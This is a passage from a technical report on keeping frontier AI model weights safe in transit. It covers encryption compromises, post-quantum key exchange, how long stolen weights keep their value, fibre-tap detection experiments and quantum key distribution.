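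Juniper said in 2013 that its products were safe because it had chosen its own constant and passed the output through a second generator. But a programming error made ScreenOS skip the second generator, and in 2012 somebody had got into Juniper's source code and replaced the company's constant with a different one. Juniper distributed the altered software in its official releases from then until December 2015. Anyone who had the matching secret and could copy the traffic could decrypt it without sending a packet.

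Checkoway and colleagues confirmed that this was practical by buying a Juniper gateway, installing a constant of their own and decrypting recorded traffic from test connections. When they wrote their paper, Juniper had refused to give further details. In September 2021 Bloomberg, citing an internal document and people involved in Juniper's investigation, reported that APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, had made the 2012 change.

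The case is worrying because Juniper and its customers had followed much of the standard advice. The generator was an official standard, and an accredited laboratory had tested the product without noticing that the second generator never ran. The altered software's output was indistinguishable from the original's, so no measurement of the traffic would have exposed the change. Juniper found the change more than three years later by reviewing its own code.

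On some connections, the gateways mixed into the key a password that both ends already shared. If the password was strong, the traffic stayed secure even though the random numbers were predictable. Checkoway and colleagues recommend mixing in such a secret to protect against failures of this kind.

### Keys, devices and endpoints

None of these failures required breaking a sound cipher, with the possible exception of the Navy's overuse of the KW-7. Walker sold the keys, the CIA and BND controlled the design of the machines, and the intruder at Juniper made the keys predictable. A longer key would not have helped in any of these three cases. Integrity tags would not have helped either, because the eavesdroppers left the messages unchanged.

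The eavesdroppers still needed copies of the traffic. Anyone with a suitable receiver could record the Navy's radio messages, but a thief who wants weights sent over a private fibre has to tap the line or get help from the people who run it. If the link is encrypted, the thief also has to get past the keys or equipment that protect it. A state agency may be able to do both, and it can record the traffic first and look for the key later.

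Controlling who can handle the keys matters more for a developer than choosing between two good ciphers. The safest arrangement is for the devices to create short-lived keys themselves and then erase them, so that no employee ever holds a key worth selling. If a long-lived key is unavoidable, requiring two people to change or export it makes a repeat of the Walker case harder but not impossible, because two people can collude, as Walker and the colleague he recruited did.

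The equipment is harder to check. A developer can ask for the source code, compare the software on its devices with the version it approved, and restrict who may install updates. These steps would not have been enough at Juniper, where the approved version had itself been altered. Encrypting at two layers, with products from different suppliers and separate keys, would reduce dependence on any single supplier.

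Even with sound keys and devices, the weights are readable on the machines at each end, because a chip can't ordinarily run a model while it is encrypted. Facebook's engineers designed their system assuming that an attacker might already be inside some of their servers. They gave each server its own private key, which never travels over the network, and made it possible to revoke one server's certificate without disturbing the rest. This limits what an intruder on one server can learn about the traffic of others, but it doesn't protect a model already in that server's memory.

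## How long must a recorded transfer stay unreadable?

An eavesdropper who cannot read a recorded transfer today can keep it and wait. The Soviets waited for Walker's keys before they could read the US Navy's messages. A thief who has no key might wait for a better computer or a new mathematical method, a strategy known as "store now, decrypt later". This works for model weights only if the recording becomes readable while the weights still matter, so the developer has to estimate how long both the encryption and the model's value will last.

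Better encryption protects only later transfers. If a developer upgrades the encryption on its links in 2027, a transfer recorded in 2026 is still protected only by the old encryption.

### What a quantum computer could and could not break

Most sites use elliptic curves to agree on a key, although some older systems use RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. The sites then encrypt the weights with AES, a symmetric cipher, so both ends use the same key.

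In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor described an algorithm with which a large quantum computer could break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. In the earlier example with the numbers 5 and 23, such a machine could recover site A's secret, 3, from the 10 that site A sent, and then calculate the shared key. Erasing the secrets after each session does not help, because the machine can recompute them from the recorded messages. The thief can then decrypt the weights with the shared key, without having to break AES.

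AES itself should hold. The best known general quantum attack, Grover's algorithm, searches 2¹²⁸ possible keys in about 2⁶⁴ steps, which have to run one after another. A machine that managed a million steps per second, a generous assumption, would need

2⁶⁴ ÷ 1,000,000 per second ≈ 18 trillion seconds, or about 585,000 years.

Spreading the search across a million machines would cut the time by a factor of only a thousand, to 585 years. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda therefore considers even AES with 128-bit keys safe, according to Ars Technica's *Contrary to popular superstition, AES 128 is just fine* (2026). With 256-bit keys, the search takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, far beyond any foreseeable machine.

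### Two ways to protect the key

The first remedy is to agree the key with mathematics that Shor's algorithm does not break. The main standard, ML-KEM, comes from the US standards agency NIST and relies on equations with small deliberate errors. Suppose the secret numbers are 3 and 7, and all arithmetic is modulo 23. Two correct equations would be

5x + 2y = 6 and 4x + 9y = 6.

The owner of the secret publishes the equations with errors of one, as 5x + 2y = 7 and 4x + 9y = 5 (modulo 23). Anyone who solves these gets x = 12 and y = 8, far from the secret values of 3 and 7. An eavesdropper can try every possibility when there are two unknowns, but ML-KEM has at least 512, which is too many. The other site uses the published equations to encrypt a random value and sends the result. The owner uses the secret to remove the errors and recover the value, from which both sites then make their key.

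Many systems combine ML-KEM with an elliptic-curve exchange, so an eavesdropper has to break both. This protects against a quantum computer and against an unexpected flaw in ML-KEM, which is the newer method.

The second remedy is a pre-shared key, which engineers load into both devices beforehand. If the devices use only that key and a symmetric cipher, the recording contains no public-key exchange for a quantum computer to attack. MACsec links often work this way already. The drawbacks are that the keys could be stolen and that the company has to deliver and replace them safely. That is manageable for two datacentres, but ten sites with a separate key for every pair would need 45 keys.

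A developer can also mix a pre-shared key into a post-quantum exchange. A thief with a complete recording must then both steal the key and break the exchange to read it. Quantum key distribution, which sends key material as faint pulses of light, is another proposal, but it needs special equipment on the line.

### How large a quantum computer would an eavesdropper need?

No existing quantum computer can break the keys that protect modern links, but estimates of the size required have fallen quickly. The estimates count physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, which are so error-prone that reliable work takes large numbers of them. Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* reports that the estimate for breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key fell from tens of millions of qubits to a million in 2025, and then to 100,000 by February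 2026. A month later the Californian company Oratomic proposed a design with about 10,000.

With so few qubits, the calculation is slow. *Expert commentary* (2026), from the Dutch research institute QuTech, gives the times for Oratomic's design and for a Google estimate based on a different kind of machine. The most recent figure comes from the French company Alice & Bob, whose "cat qubits" are designed to suppress one of the two main types of error. Ivezic (2026) reported it in October in *Alice & Bob*.

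| Estimate | Key | Physical qubits | Time for one key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oratomic, March 2026 | Elliptic curve, 256 bits | 10,000 | Almost 3 years |
| Oratomic, March 2026 | Elliptic curve, 256 bits | 26,000 | About 10 days |
| Google, March 2026 | Elliptic curve, 256 bits | About 500,000 | About 10 minutes |
| Alice & Bob, October 2026 | RSA, 2,048 bits | 22,593 | 3 days |

These figures don't form a single trend because they assume different machines, none of which exists. According to *4,099 Qubits*, only the twentyfold drop between the 2019 and 2025 estimates is a direct comparison, because both assumed the same hardware and error-correction method.

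The time per key matters less to someone stealing weights than to an agency that reads email in bulk. Ten days per key would be far too slow for millions of conversations but acceptable for one frontier model. But a developer may spread a transfer over many connections, each with its own key. With 100 connections, Oratomic's larger machine would need 1,000 days to break all the keys, while Google's would need about 17 hours.

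### Official deadlines and what cloud providers have done

NIST published its first post-quantum standards in 2024 and aims to complete the transition by 2035. The NSA's target is 2031, according to Security Boulevard's *Google Aggressively Targets 2029 to Migrate Fully to PQC* (2026). On 1 December 2026, NSA (2026) told the owners, operators and suppliers of US national security systems to accelerate the transition immediately. New equipment for those systems faces a deadline of 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *NSA Warns Future Quantum Computers Could Break Widely Used Public-Key Cryptography* (2026). These rules do not cover a commercial developer's private fibre unless it is part of such a system.

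Google has set itself a deadline of 2029 for replacing systems vulnerable to quantum computers. Its *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear* attributes the date to progress in quantum hardware and error correction, and to falling estimates of the quantum computing resources needed for factoring. Deadlines like this are targets rather than forecasts of when a quantum computer capable of breaking those systems will arrive, and the planners presumably allowed some margin.

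Protecting key agreement is more urgent than protecting the digital signatures devices use to prove their identity. An eavesdropper can attack a recorded key exchange years later, but an impersonator must forge a datacentre's signature while the connection is being set up. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, gives this as the reason engineers have deployed ML-KEM more widely than the new signature schemes.

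Google's post-quantum encryption is well ahead on its internal traffic compared with its customers' private lines. Google added a post-quantum key exchange to ALTS before NIST had finished its standards. Each ALTS key is temporary, so Google could change the method later without keeping old data readable. Google Cloud has since moved the key exchanges for internal traffic to ML-KEM. Post-quantum protection for Cloud VPN and Interconnect, which connect customers' own sites to Google, was still due in 2026 and 2027, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Cloud Targets 2027 for First Major Post-Quantum Security Milestone*.

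According to the same article, Microsoft and Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, share the 2029 target. More than 65 per cent of the human traffic reaching Cloudflare already has post-quantum encryption. That figure covers traffic from people's browsers, and backbone links between datacentres may be further ahead or behind.

### Has AI weakened the ciphers?

In 2026 AI systems produced several results in cryptography that sounded alarming. In September Eric Lu, of the AI company Cognition, factored an RSA challenge number of 862 bits with the help of an AI agent. Sixteen days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored one of 896 bits using Claude. *New RSA number factored*, a blog post, compares the first number with the 2,048-bit minimum that experts recommend today. It rates 862 bits as equivalent to a 74-bit symmetric key and 2,048 bits as equivalent to 107. Each extra bit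 doubles the work, so the recommended key is harder by a factor of

2¹⁰⁷⁻⁷⁴ = 2³³ ≈ 8.6 billion.

The factoring records are a good reason to retire 1,024-bit RSA keys. They matter little for a modern transfer, because its key usually comes from an elliptic-curve exchange, whose security does not depend on factoring being hard.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two other attacks that the company had published in July, one on HAWK and one on a version of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real cipher. HAWK was a candidate for a future signature standard, and nobody had deployed it. The attack roughly halved its security in bits, according to Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026). Roberta Faux, head of cryptography at the security company Arqit, said in Live Science's *AI found a weakness in one of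 the world's most studied encryption* that users did not need to change anything. She was more interested in AI's ability to examine thousands of obscure ciphers that experts had never had time to study, which is a good reason to avoid such ciphers.

October's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis was a deeper mathematical result. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with n yes-or-no variables, and held that any method of solving every such puzzle needs time that grows exponentially with n. OpenAI's AI found a faster method. The result is about very large puzzles, while AES has a fixed size, so a method that beats exponential growth could still be slower than trying every AES key. If writing an AES-256 key search as a 3-SAT puzzle takes 10,000 variables, for example, the method would have to cut the work from 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps to below 2²⁵⁶ to be an improvement.

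But researchers have already used the refutation to devise attacks that run on ordinary computers and target structured lattices, the kind of mathematics behind ML-KEM. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes these attacks as "slightly subexponential-time". The group (CIRG) is a panel of 21 cryptographers that formed in November amid rumours that an AI company had broken widely used encryption.

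Its statement was mainly about a separate quantum algorithm, which Anthropic published on 30 November, for the kind of problem that ML-KEM relies on. The algorithm's running time grows roughly as n^(log n), where n is the size of each structured component. Ignoring constants, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the running time from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹, whereas a running time of 2ⁿ would rise from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². But the constants are enormous, and stronger versions of ML-KEM add components while n stays at 256. CIRG calculated that an attack on even the smallest version would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. The older attacks need far fewer operations but are still impractical.

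CIRG expects the new attack to improve but does not know whether it will ever threaten real systems. It still recommends continuing the move to post-quantum methods, because a quantum computer could break the existing ones with far fewer resources. It also recommends the highest security level each application can support, hybrids of different methods, and systems that let engineers replace a method quickly. NIST has already chosen a backup for ML-KEM, called HQC, that uses different mathematics (Otto, 2026, *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*). Ryan advises users of ML-KEM to do nothing for now, because a hurried change could introduce a worse mistake.

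Encryption may have weaknesses beyond those already published. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the NSA's December warning followed private disclosures by AI companies of previously unknown weaknesses in current encryption. Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, attributes the disclosures to OpenAI and Anthropic and says they are distinct from the published lattice papers. Government agencies said in a joint statement that recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography, according to EconoTimes' *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026). That wording doesn't rule out a narrower or later threat. Outsiders can't judge the unpublished findings, but a developer can avoid relying on a single mathematical assumption to keep its weights secret.

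### How long do stolen weights keep their value?

A stolen model loses most of its commercial value once developers publish the weights of an equally good one. Its useful life is therefore roughly the time by which the best of these open-weight models lag behind the best closed models. The research group Epoch AI estimated that lag at about a year in 2024, and at about three months on average in October 2025. At the end of 2026, the best open-weight models are still some months behind.

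Three months is probably too short for planning. Epoch's later figure comes from benchmark scores, and a model can match a rival on benchmarks while doing worse at real work. Developers also withhold some of their strongest models for a time, which gives a thief a longer lead. One to two years seems a reasonable guess for the commercial life of a frontier model's weights.

Suppose an eavesdropper records a transfer in December 2026, and a state builds a quantum computer that can break its key exchange at the end of 2031. The model is then five years old, and even if open-weight models trail it by two years, free equivalents have been available since the end of 2028. The recording is worthless to a thief who wants to compete with the developer. On this reasoning, "store now, decrypt later" attacks are a much smaller danger for weights than for military plans or the names of spies.

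The strongest reason for doubt is that some abilities stay dangerous however many better models exist. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon in 2026 could presumably still do so in 2036, and a thief can remove its refusals. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials worry about encrypted data that could still do damage a decade after it is collected. Help with hacking should become outdated faster, because defenders can patch software in a way that nobody can patch human biology.

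If open-weight models have the same dangerous ability by 2031, the stolen copy adds little. But they might not, because their developers could filter out hazardous knowledge or stop publishing weights above a certain level of ability, and governments could require them to. An old stolen model might then be one of the few unrestricted models with that ability. A long pause in frontier development would also keep a stolen model valuable, since it would stay close to the frontier for years.

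Weights may also have lasting value for research. A rival could study how the developer designed the model, try to extract private text that it memorised in training, or look for weaknesses that its successors inherited. If the developer built later models from the same base, an attacker could practise on the old weights before attacking a current product. The value of all this after five years is uncertain, because researchers elsewhere may have found or published the same methods by then.

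A developer can't know which of its models will still matter in ten years, but it can use ML-KEM to protect every transfer. At its highest security level, ML-KEM adds about 3 kilobytes to connection setup, less than two billionths of the illustrative 2-terabyte transfer. Leaving the key exchange open to a future quantum computer therefore saves almost nothing, even if an old recording is unlikely to become dangerous.

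## Can the owner of a fibre detect a tap?

Encryption doesn't show the owner of a fibre that someone has copied a transfer, but measuring the light might. A tap has to divert some of the light to copy the signal, so it weakens the light that travels on even if it leaves the data unchanged. Installing the tap usually disturbs the cable too. The owner can recognise these effects only if they differ enough from those of temperature changes, passing traffic and repairs.

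### The trace that a tap leaves

*Joint Communication and Eavesdropper Detection on the Lossy Bosonic Channel* (2024) models a fibre as a chain of beam splitters. Each splitter passes on a fraction of the light, written τ, and loses the rest. If the sender puts in power P, the power that arrives is

P × τ₁ × τ₂ × … × τₙ.

A tap adds another factor to this product. No factor can exceed 1, so a tap anywhere on the line can only lower the received power. *Quantum Information-Theoretic Analysis of Optical Fiber Sensing via Stimulated Brillouin Scattering* (2026) models a passive tap as adding no noise of its own, so in that model the owner has to look for the missing light.

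The receiver measures only the final product, and a dirty connector or an accidental bend lowers it as well. The glass itself also loses most of the light over a long distance. At 0.2 decibels per kilometre, the figure in the same model, the share that survives 80 kilometres is

10^(−0.2 × 80 ÷ 10) = 10^(−1.6) ≈ 2.5 per cent.

An owner therefore has to compare the received power with the line's usual level, which takes a reliable record of what is usual.

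Amplifiers along the route can hide part of the power loss caused by a tap. In *Fiber Eavesdropping Detection and Location in Optical Communication System* (2025), researchers in China tapped a 40-kilometre laboratory link that had an amplifier at each end. The tap was conspicuous, cutting the power in the fibre by more than half. After the second amplifier, power was down by only about 30 per cent, but noise had risen relative to the signal. An owner who records power and noise at every amplifier therefore has more evidence than one who checks only the far end.

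Bending or squeezing a fibre also changes the polarisation of its light, the direction in which the light's electric field oscillates. In the Chinese experiment, the polarisation jumped when the researchers closed their device on the fibre and again when they opened it. Digging up a cable or opening its casing also causes vibration. Unlike the loss of light, which lasts as long as the tap does, these signs can be brief, so the owner has to be recording when they occur.

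A tap installed before monitoring began is harder to recognise because the baseline measurements already include its effect. This is a particular problem for a company that leases fibre or buys an old cable. The company can ask for the builders' measurements from when they finished the line, if anyone kept them, and inspect the route before relying on its own baseline.

Optical monitoring also can't rule out copying inside a carrier's equipment. A switch that has turned the light into electrical signals can send a copy elsewhere without removing any light from the customer's fibre. If the MUSCULAR tap was in a switch, Google and Yahoo probably could not have found it by measuring light.

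### What each monitoring method measures

Received power is the easiest quantity to monitor, because network equipment commonly measures it already. It is also the least specific to tapping, since an ordinary bend in the fibre can also reduce it. Some taps take too little light to set off a conventional power alarm, according to *Detection of Optical Network Breaches through ML-Based State of Polarization Analysis* (Sadighi, 2026), a doctoral thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden.

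Reflectometry can show where the light is going missing. An optical time-domain reflectometer sends a pulse into the fibre and times the light that comes back. Microscopic irregularities in the glass scatter a little light from every point, and light from farther away arrives later. Light travels through glass at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so if the returning signal drops abruptly after 0.1 milliseconds, the cause is at a distance of

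200,000 km/s × 0.0001 s ÷ 2 = 10 km.

The division by two allows for the return journey. The Chinese researchers saw such a drop when they tapped a 30-kilometre fibre about 10 kilometres from one end.

The length of the pulse limits how precisely a reflectometer can locate a fault. A pulse lasting 100 nanoseconds is 20 metres long in the glass, so the instrument can't separate two faults less than about 10 metres apart. A longer pulse returns more light and works over greater distances, but is less precise. According to Sadighi, one measurement takes from a few seconds to minutes, which is too slow to catch some brief disturbances, and the strong test pulses can interfere with data unless engineers give them a separate wavelength. Optical amplifiers also contain one-way components that block the returning light, so engineers have to measure each stretch between amplifiers separately.

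Researchers have built more sensitive instruments in the laboratory. *Eavesdropper localization for quantum and classical channels via nonlinear scattering* (2023) describes one that used sound waves in the glass to locate taps with centimetre precision. It also distinguished between standard fibres from three manufacturers, so it could reveal a spliced-in piece of different glass. A commercial reflectometer could not reproduce these results. Better detectors might improve such instruments, since in the 2026 model of this kind of sensing, counting single photons comes close to the best precision that quantum physics allows with a very weak test signal.

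Polarisation monitoring is attractive because many long-distance links already have the hardware. Their coherent receivers measure the strength, phase and polarisation of the light to recover the data, and software can use the same readings to look for disturbances. The receivers also measure signal quality and error rates. All these readings are available continuously while the link carries traffic, without test pulses.

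However, the receiver measures only the combined effect of everything along the route, so it can't locate a disturbance by itself. The Chinese researchers identified the stretch of fibre they had tapped by comparing readings from receivers at successive points in a network. An owner can also send signals in both directions and compare when a disturbance shows up at each end, which requires closely synchronised clocks. Either way, a reflectometer can then narrow down the position.

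Distributed acoustic sensing turns the fibre into a row of vibration sensors. An instrument at one end sends pulses of very pure laser light into it and measures small changes in the phase of the light scattered back. A vibration stretches the glass slightly, which changes the phase at that point. According to Sadighi, some systems cover more than 100 kilometres and can pick up footsteps, digging or vehicles near a buried cable. Such a system could warn the owner before anyone reaches the glass.

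Acoustic sensing instruments cost tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars each and produce large amounts of data. Sadighi writes that acoustic sensing typically needs an unlit fibre, which many routes don't have. But *Threat Classification on Deployed Optical Networks Using MIMO Digital Fiber Sensing* (2024) describes a variant that does not affect data transmission. Its classifier identified types of digging in field recordings with 93 per cent accuracy. The team had earlier detected and located digging along 57 kilometres of fibre buried in sand. Most digging near a cable has nothing to do with espionage, so the owner still has to find out who is digging.

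All of these methods need physical inspection to confirm what caused an alarm. Inspection is slow when staff don't know where to look. NSA's search for the first Moscow typewriter bug, for example, took two months. A reflectometer can narrow the search from tens of kilometres of cable to a few metres, although at sea a ship still has to go there. Staff also have to check equipment rooms for unused or badly secured monitoring ports, which Sadighi lists among the weak points of optical networks. For classified lines, the US government makes inspection easier by requiring protected distribution systems, which use hardened or alarmed conduit.

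### How well the detectors work in experiments

Most recent experiments detect taps by applying machine learning to measurements of polarisation. In Sadighi's field tests, an analyser recorded changes in polarisation 2,000 times a second. Software divided the recording into quarter-second samples and calculated how strongly the polarisation varied at each frequency. A steady vibration from a machine produces a peak at one frequency, while a tap that bends the fibre produces changes across a broad range of frequencies. A classifier learned these patterns from labelled examples of taps, harmless bends, vibrations and undisturbed fibre.

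The field tests used two cables in Dublin, one 150 metres long and the other 10.5 kilometres long under the city's streets. An early classifier identified 86.5 per cent of samples correctly across the two. A neural network later reached 98.57 per cent on the short cable and 92.26 per cent on the long one, even though it had to recognise more types of event. The longer cable was more exposed to disturbance from traffic and temperature changes. Confusing two kinds of vibration counts as a mistake in these percentages, so they are not the share of taps detected.

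A further test used a 200-gigabit-per-second data channel, which is closer to the conditions on a link that carries weights. The signal went round a 63.4-kilometre ring in a working network and through 40 kilometres of spooled fibre in the laboratory, where the team applied the disturbances. The classifier caught 99.6 per cent of the tap samples and mistook 1.0 per cent of the harmless-bend samples for taps. The polarisation of a data signal changes billions of times a second, which might have hidden the slower effect of a tap, but the analyser averaged out these rapid changes.

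Qin, Gong and colleagues, in *Experimental Demonstration of Bending Eavesdropping Detection in Optical Communications*, used a neural network to detect eavesdropping from the readings of a coherent receiver at the end of 80 kilometres of laboratory fibre. The network, which included simplified physics of how light changes in the glass, had only to distinguish eavesdropping from normal transmission. It did so with 99.02 per cent accuracy on a mixture of two simulated taps. They simulated the taps by removing light with optical couplers, so the experiment tested whether the network could recognise a tap's effect on the signal, not the disturbance from installing one.

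All of these classifiers were trained on examples of tapping. Sadighi also tried a detector trained only on normal operation, which flagged everything else and so could help against a kind of tap that nobody has recorded. In this laboratory test, the normal samples came from a fibre with a harmless vibration. On a cable with several protective layers, the detector caught 99.83 per cent of tap samples and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of normal ones. On bare fibre, it caught nearly as many taps but wrongly flagged 10.67 per cent of normal samples. A different method, which grouped similar samples without training, gave far fewer false alarms on bare fibre but missed more than half of the tap samples.

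| Experiment | Fibre | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadighi, trained on normal operation only | 2 km, protected cable | Laboratory | 99.83% of tap samples caught, 2% of normal samples flagged |
| Sadighi, trained on normal operation only | 2 km, bare fibre | Laboratory | 99.75% caught, 10.67% of normal samples flagged |
| Sadighi, neural network | 0.15 km each way | Field | 98.57% of all samples correct |
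| Sadighi, neural network | 10.5 km each way | Field | 92.26% of all samples correct |
| Sadighi, data-carrying channel | 63.4 km ring and 40 km spool | Live network, taps in the laboratory | 99.6% of tap samples caught, 1.0% of harmless-bend samples called taps |
| *Fiber Eavesdropping Detection and Location in Optical Communication System* | 40 km | Laboratory | 99.77% correct across ten types of event |
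| Qin and colleagues | 80 km | Laboratory | 99.02% correct, tap or no tap |

These results probably overstate how well a detector would perform in daily use. The researchers made the taps themselves and knew when each one began. In at least two of Sadighi's data sets, each event was a single 20-minute recording, which the team divided at random into training and test samples. A test sample could therefore come from a fraction of a second after a training sample, when the temperature was the same and the same lorry was passing overhead. Sadighi did test one trained detector on a new tap as it happened, and it was right 98.2 per cent of the time, but that test lasted one minute.

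A working network also has more kinds of disturbance than an experiment. Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Train Flow Sensing and Positioning via In-Service Polarization Reuse*, tracked passing trains for two weeks from the polarisation of light in a city network. They wanted to monitor railway traffic, but a tap detector would have to ignore every train. In *Real-Time Monitoring of Cable Break in a Live Fiber Network* (2023), the changes in polarisation associated with a break were much stronger than any in weeks of normal operation. But a break disturbs a cable far more than a tap does, so this is better evidence for predicting cuts than for detecting taps.

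Companies have begun to sell the technology. In a presentation published by the European research network organisation GÉANT (2026), an offshore cable operator promoted polarisation sensing as a tamper alarm. One recording, from November 2024, shows what the operator described as a permanent change in a fibre's physical position. This is evidence that the sensor can register lasting changes on a real cable, but it does not establish how often the sensor would raise false alarms.

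### Why a detector may fail on another fibre

A detector that works on one line can fail on another. Sadighi trained a classifier on a 21-kilometre unlit fibre in Dublin to distinguish between an undisturbed fibre, a harmless bend and a tap. When tested on the 63.4-kilometre ring, it was right 8.11 per cent of the time, while random guessing would have been right about a third of the time. Training on the ring and testing on the Dublin fibre gave an accuracy of 60.59 per cent, and training on both lines raised it to 91.11 per cent.

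*Variational Autoencoder Domain Adaptation for Cross-System Generalization in ML-Based SOP Monitoring* (Sadighi, Karlsson and colleagues, 2026) describes a partial remedy. The team first trained a neural network on unlabelled recordings from both lines. The network learned to compress each recording into a short description and rebuild it, which encouraged it to keep features common to both lines. The team then trained a classifier on these descriptions, using labels from only one line. Accuracy on the other line rose to 95.3 per cent in one direction and 73.5 per cent when the lines' roles were swapped.

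The two lines differed in length, wavelength and equipment, so the experiment can't show which difference caused the failure. A detector might transfer better between two similar fibres. The remedy still requires recordings from the new line, which would be a heavy burden for a carrier with thousands of links. A developer with a few private routes could train a separate detector for each and stage its own test taps. It would have to repeat some of this work after repairs or equipment changes, because Sadighi expects detectors to need retraining as a network changes.

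### How many alarms would be real taps?

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if taps are rare. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a private link has 1,000 harmless disturbances a year and that the detector flags 2 per cent of them. Suppose also that the chance of a tap is 1 in 1,000 each year and that the detector catches 95 per cent of taps. The expected numbers of alarms are

False alarms: 1,000 × 0.02 = 20 a year

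Real alarms: 0.001 × 0.95 = 0.00095 a year

20 ÷ 0.00095 ≈ 21,000.

About one alarm in 21,000 is therefore caused by a tap. An owner with this one link would wait more than a thousand years on average for a real alarm, and staff who have seen only false alarms may stop investigating new ones properly.

The detector could still be worth having. Twenty alarms a year is one every two or three weeks, and a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model can afford to send someone to look each time. The share of alarms that are real also depends heavily on the chance of a tap, which nobody outside the intelligence services can estimate well. If a state's interest in a developer raised the yearly chance to 1 in 10, about one alarm in 210 would be real.

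A second method can remove many of the false alarms. If a reflectometer check dismissed 98 per cent of them and confirmed 95 per cent of real taps, the owner would have 0.4 false alarms a year, and about one remaining alarm in 440 would be a tap. This assumes that the two methods' errors are unrelated. In practice, an accidental bend might both disturb the polarisation and show up on the reflectometer, so the improvement would be smaller.

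The example counts disturbances, whereas most published error rates are per sample. Sadighi warns that the software makes more mistakes the more often it analyses the line. A detector that examines four samples a second makes 345,600 decisions a day. If it wrongly flagged 2 per cent of them and reported each one separately, it would raise 6,912 false alarms a day. Engineers can require several suspicious samples in a row before the system raises an alarm, but one passing train can disturb many consecutive samples. A buyer comparing products needs to know how many false alarms each one raises per month on a working line, rather than its accuracy in a test.

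### Quantum key distribution

Quantum key distribution can detect eavesdropping because anyone who measures the light carrying the key risks changing it. In the best-known scheme, the sender encodes each bit in the polarisation of a single photon, choosing at random between an upright and a diagonal setting. The receiver also chooses a setting at random for each measurement. The two ends then compare their settings over an ordinary connection and keep only the bits where the settings matched.

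Suppose an eavesdropper measures every photon and sends a replacement. The eavesdropper has to guess the setting and is wrong half the time. After a wrong guess, the receiver gets the wrong bit half the time, so a quarter of the bits that the two ends keep are wrong. If they compare 20 of these bits, the probability of seeing no errors is

(3/4)²⁰ ≈ 0.3 per cent.

Real equipment causes some errors too, so the two ends tolerate a low error rate and shorten the key to remove anything an eavesdropper might have learned.

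This protection covers only the key. The sites then use the key to encrypt the weights with an ordinary cipher and send them as much brighter light pulses. An eavesdropper can copy those pulses without measuring the photons that carried the key. A clean result from quantum key distribution is therefore no evidence that the data line is free of taps, though a tap would yield only ciphertext.

The main security agencies in Britain and the United States are unenthusiastic about quantum key distribution. In *Quantum networking technologies* (August 2025), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) accepts that the physics can guarantee detection of a tap. But the technology doesn't prove who is at the other end, so its users need another method for that, such as pre-shared keys or post-quantum cryptography. Post-quantum cryptography can already agree keys by itself. The NCSC also worries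 that combining quantum hardware with existing networks adds complexity and could introduce new weaknesses. It will not support the technology for government or military use, and advises other sectors not to rely on it alone.

In guidance published in October 2020, NSA (2020) does not recommend quantum key distribution for US national security systems unless a list of limitations is overcome. The Quantum Insider's *NSA Says Quantum Key Distribution Are Currently Impractical* (2020) reports that NSA considers post-quantum cryptography cheaper and easier to maintain than quantum key distribution, and did not expect to certify any quantum key distribution products for those systems.

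Sych, Kodukhov and colleagues (2023), in *Applicability of QKD*, dispute NSA's position and stress that QKD's security can be proved. They work for Terra Quantum, a quantum technology company, so they have a commercial interest in the answer. The proof is an advantage over post-quantum methods, which rest on mathematical problems that someone might learn to solve. But the proof applies to an idealised model of the equipment, and a state could attack the actual devices.

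Some of the agencies' objections to quantum key distribution matter less for a link between two datacentres than for a large network. Two sites can prove their identity to each other with a pre-shared key, but mixing that key into a post-quantum exchange would give them much of the same protection without special hardware. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, sees a possible niche for quantum key distribution as an extra layer on point-to-point links, and a private line between datacentres is such a link. But ANSSI's *Should Quantum Key Distribution be Used for Secure Communications?* warns that spending on the technology should not take money away from defending against current attacks, very few of which exploit weaknesses in cryptography.

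## How plausible is a tap compared with other ways of stealing weights?

A developer that spends heavily on protecting its fibre has less to spend on protecting its servers and guarding against theft by staff, so it needs some idea of how likely a tap is compared with other kinds of theft. The usual starting point is RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), which lists 38 attack routes and estimates how likely different attackers are to succeed with each.

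### RAND's list of attack routes

Nevo and colleagues gathered the routes from published sources and interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. They kept a route if they found a real case of it, or if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely. They also kept a few advanced routes that several experts said states had used, although there was no public evidence of this.

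Ways of stealing weights fall into nine categories: running unauthorised code, misusing genuine credentials, undermining access controls, getting around them, attacks specific to AI systems, unusual access to data or networks, physical access, attacks through suppliers, and recruiting or pressuring people. Eavesdropping and wiretaps come under unusual access to data or networks.

The experts estimated each route's chance of success separately for RAND's five classes of attacker, from amateurs (OC1) to the most capable states (OC5). They scored the chance that a single operation would succeed from 1 (up to 20 per cent) to 5 (more than 80 per cent), allowing for whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk. An operation counts as a success if it directly helps the attacker towards the weights, even if further steps are needed. The table gives the scores for some routes.

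| Route | Criminals and insiders (OC3) | Standard state operations (OC4) | Top-priority state operations (OC5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving employees | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Newly found software flaws | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Suppliers' equipment and services | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Less secure copies of sensitive data | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 4 | 4 | 5 |
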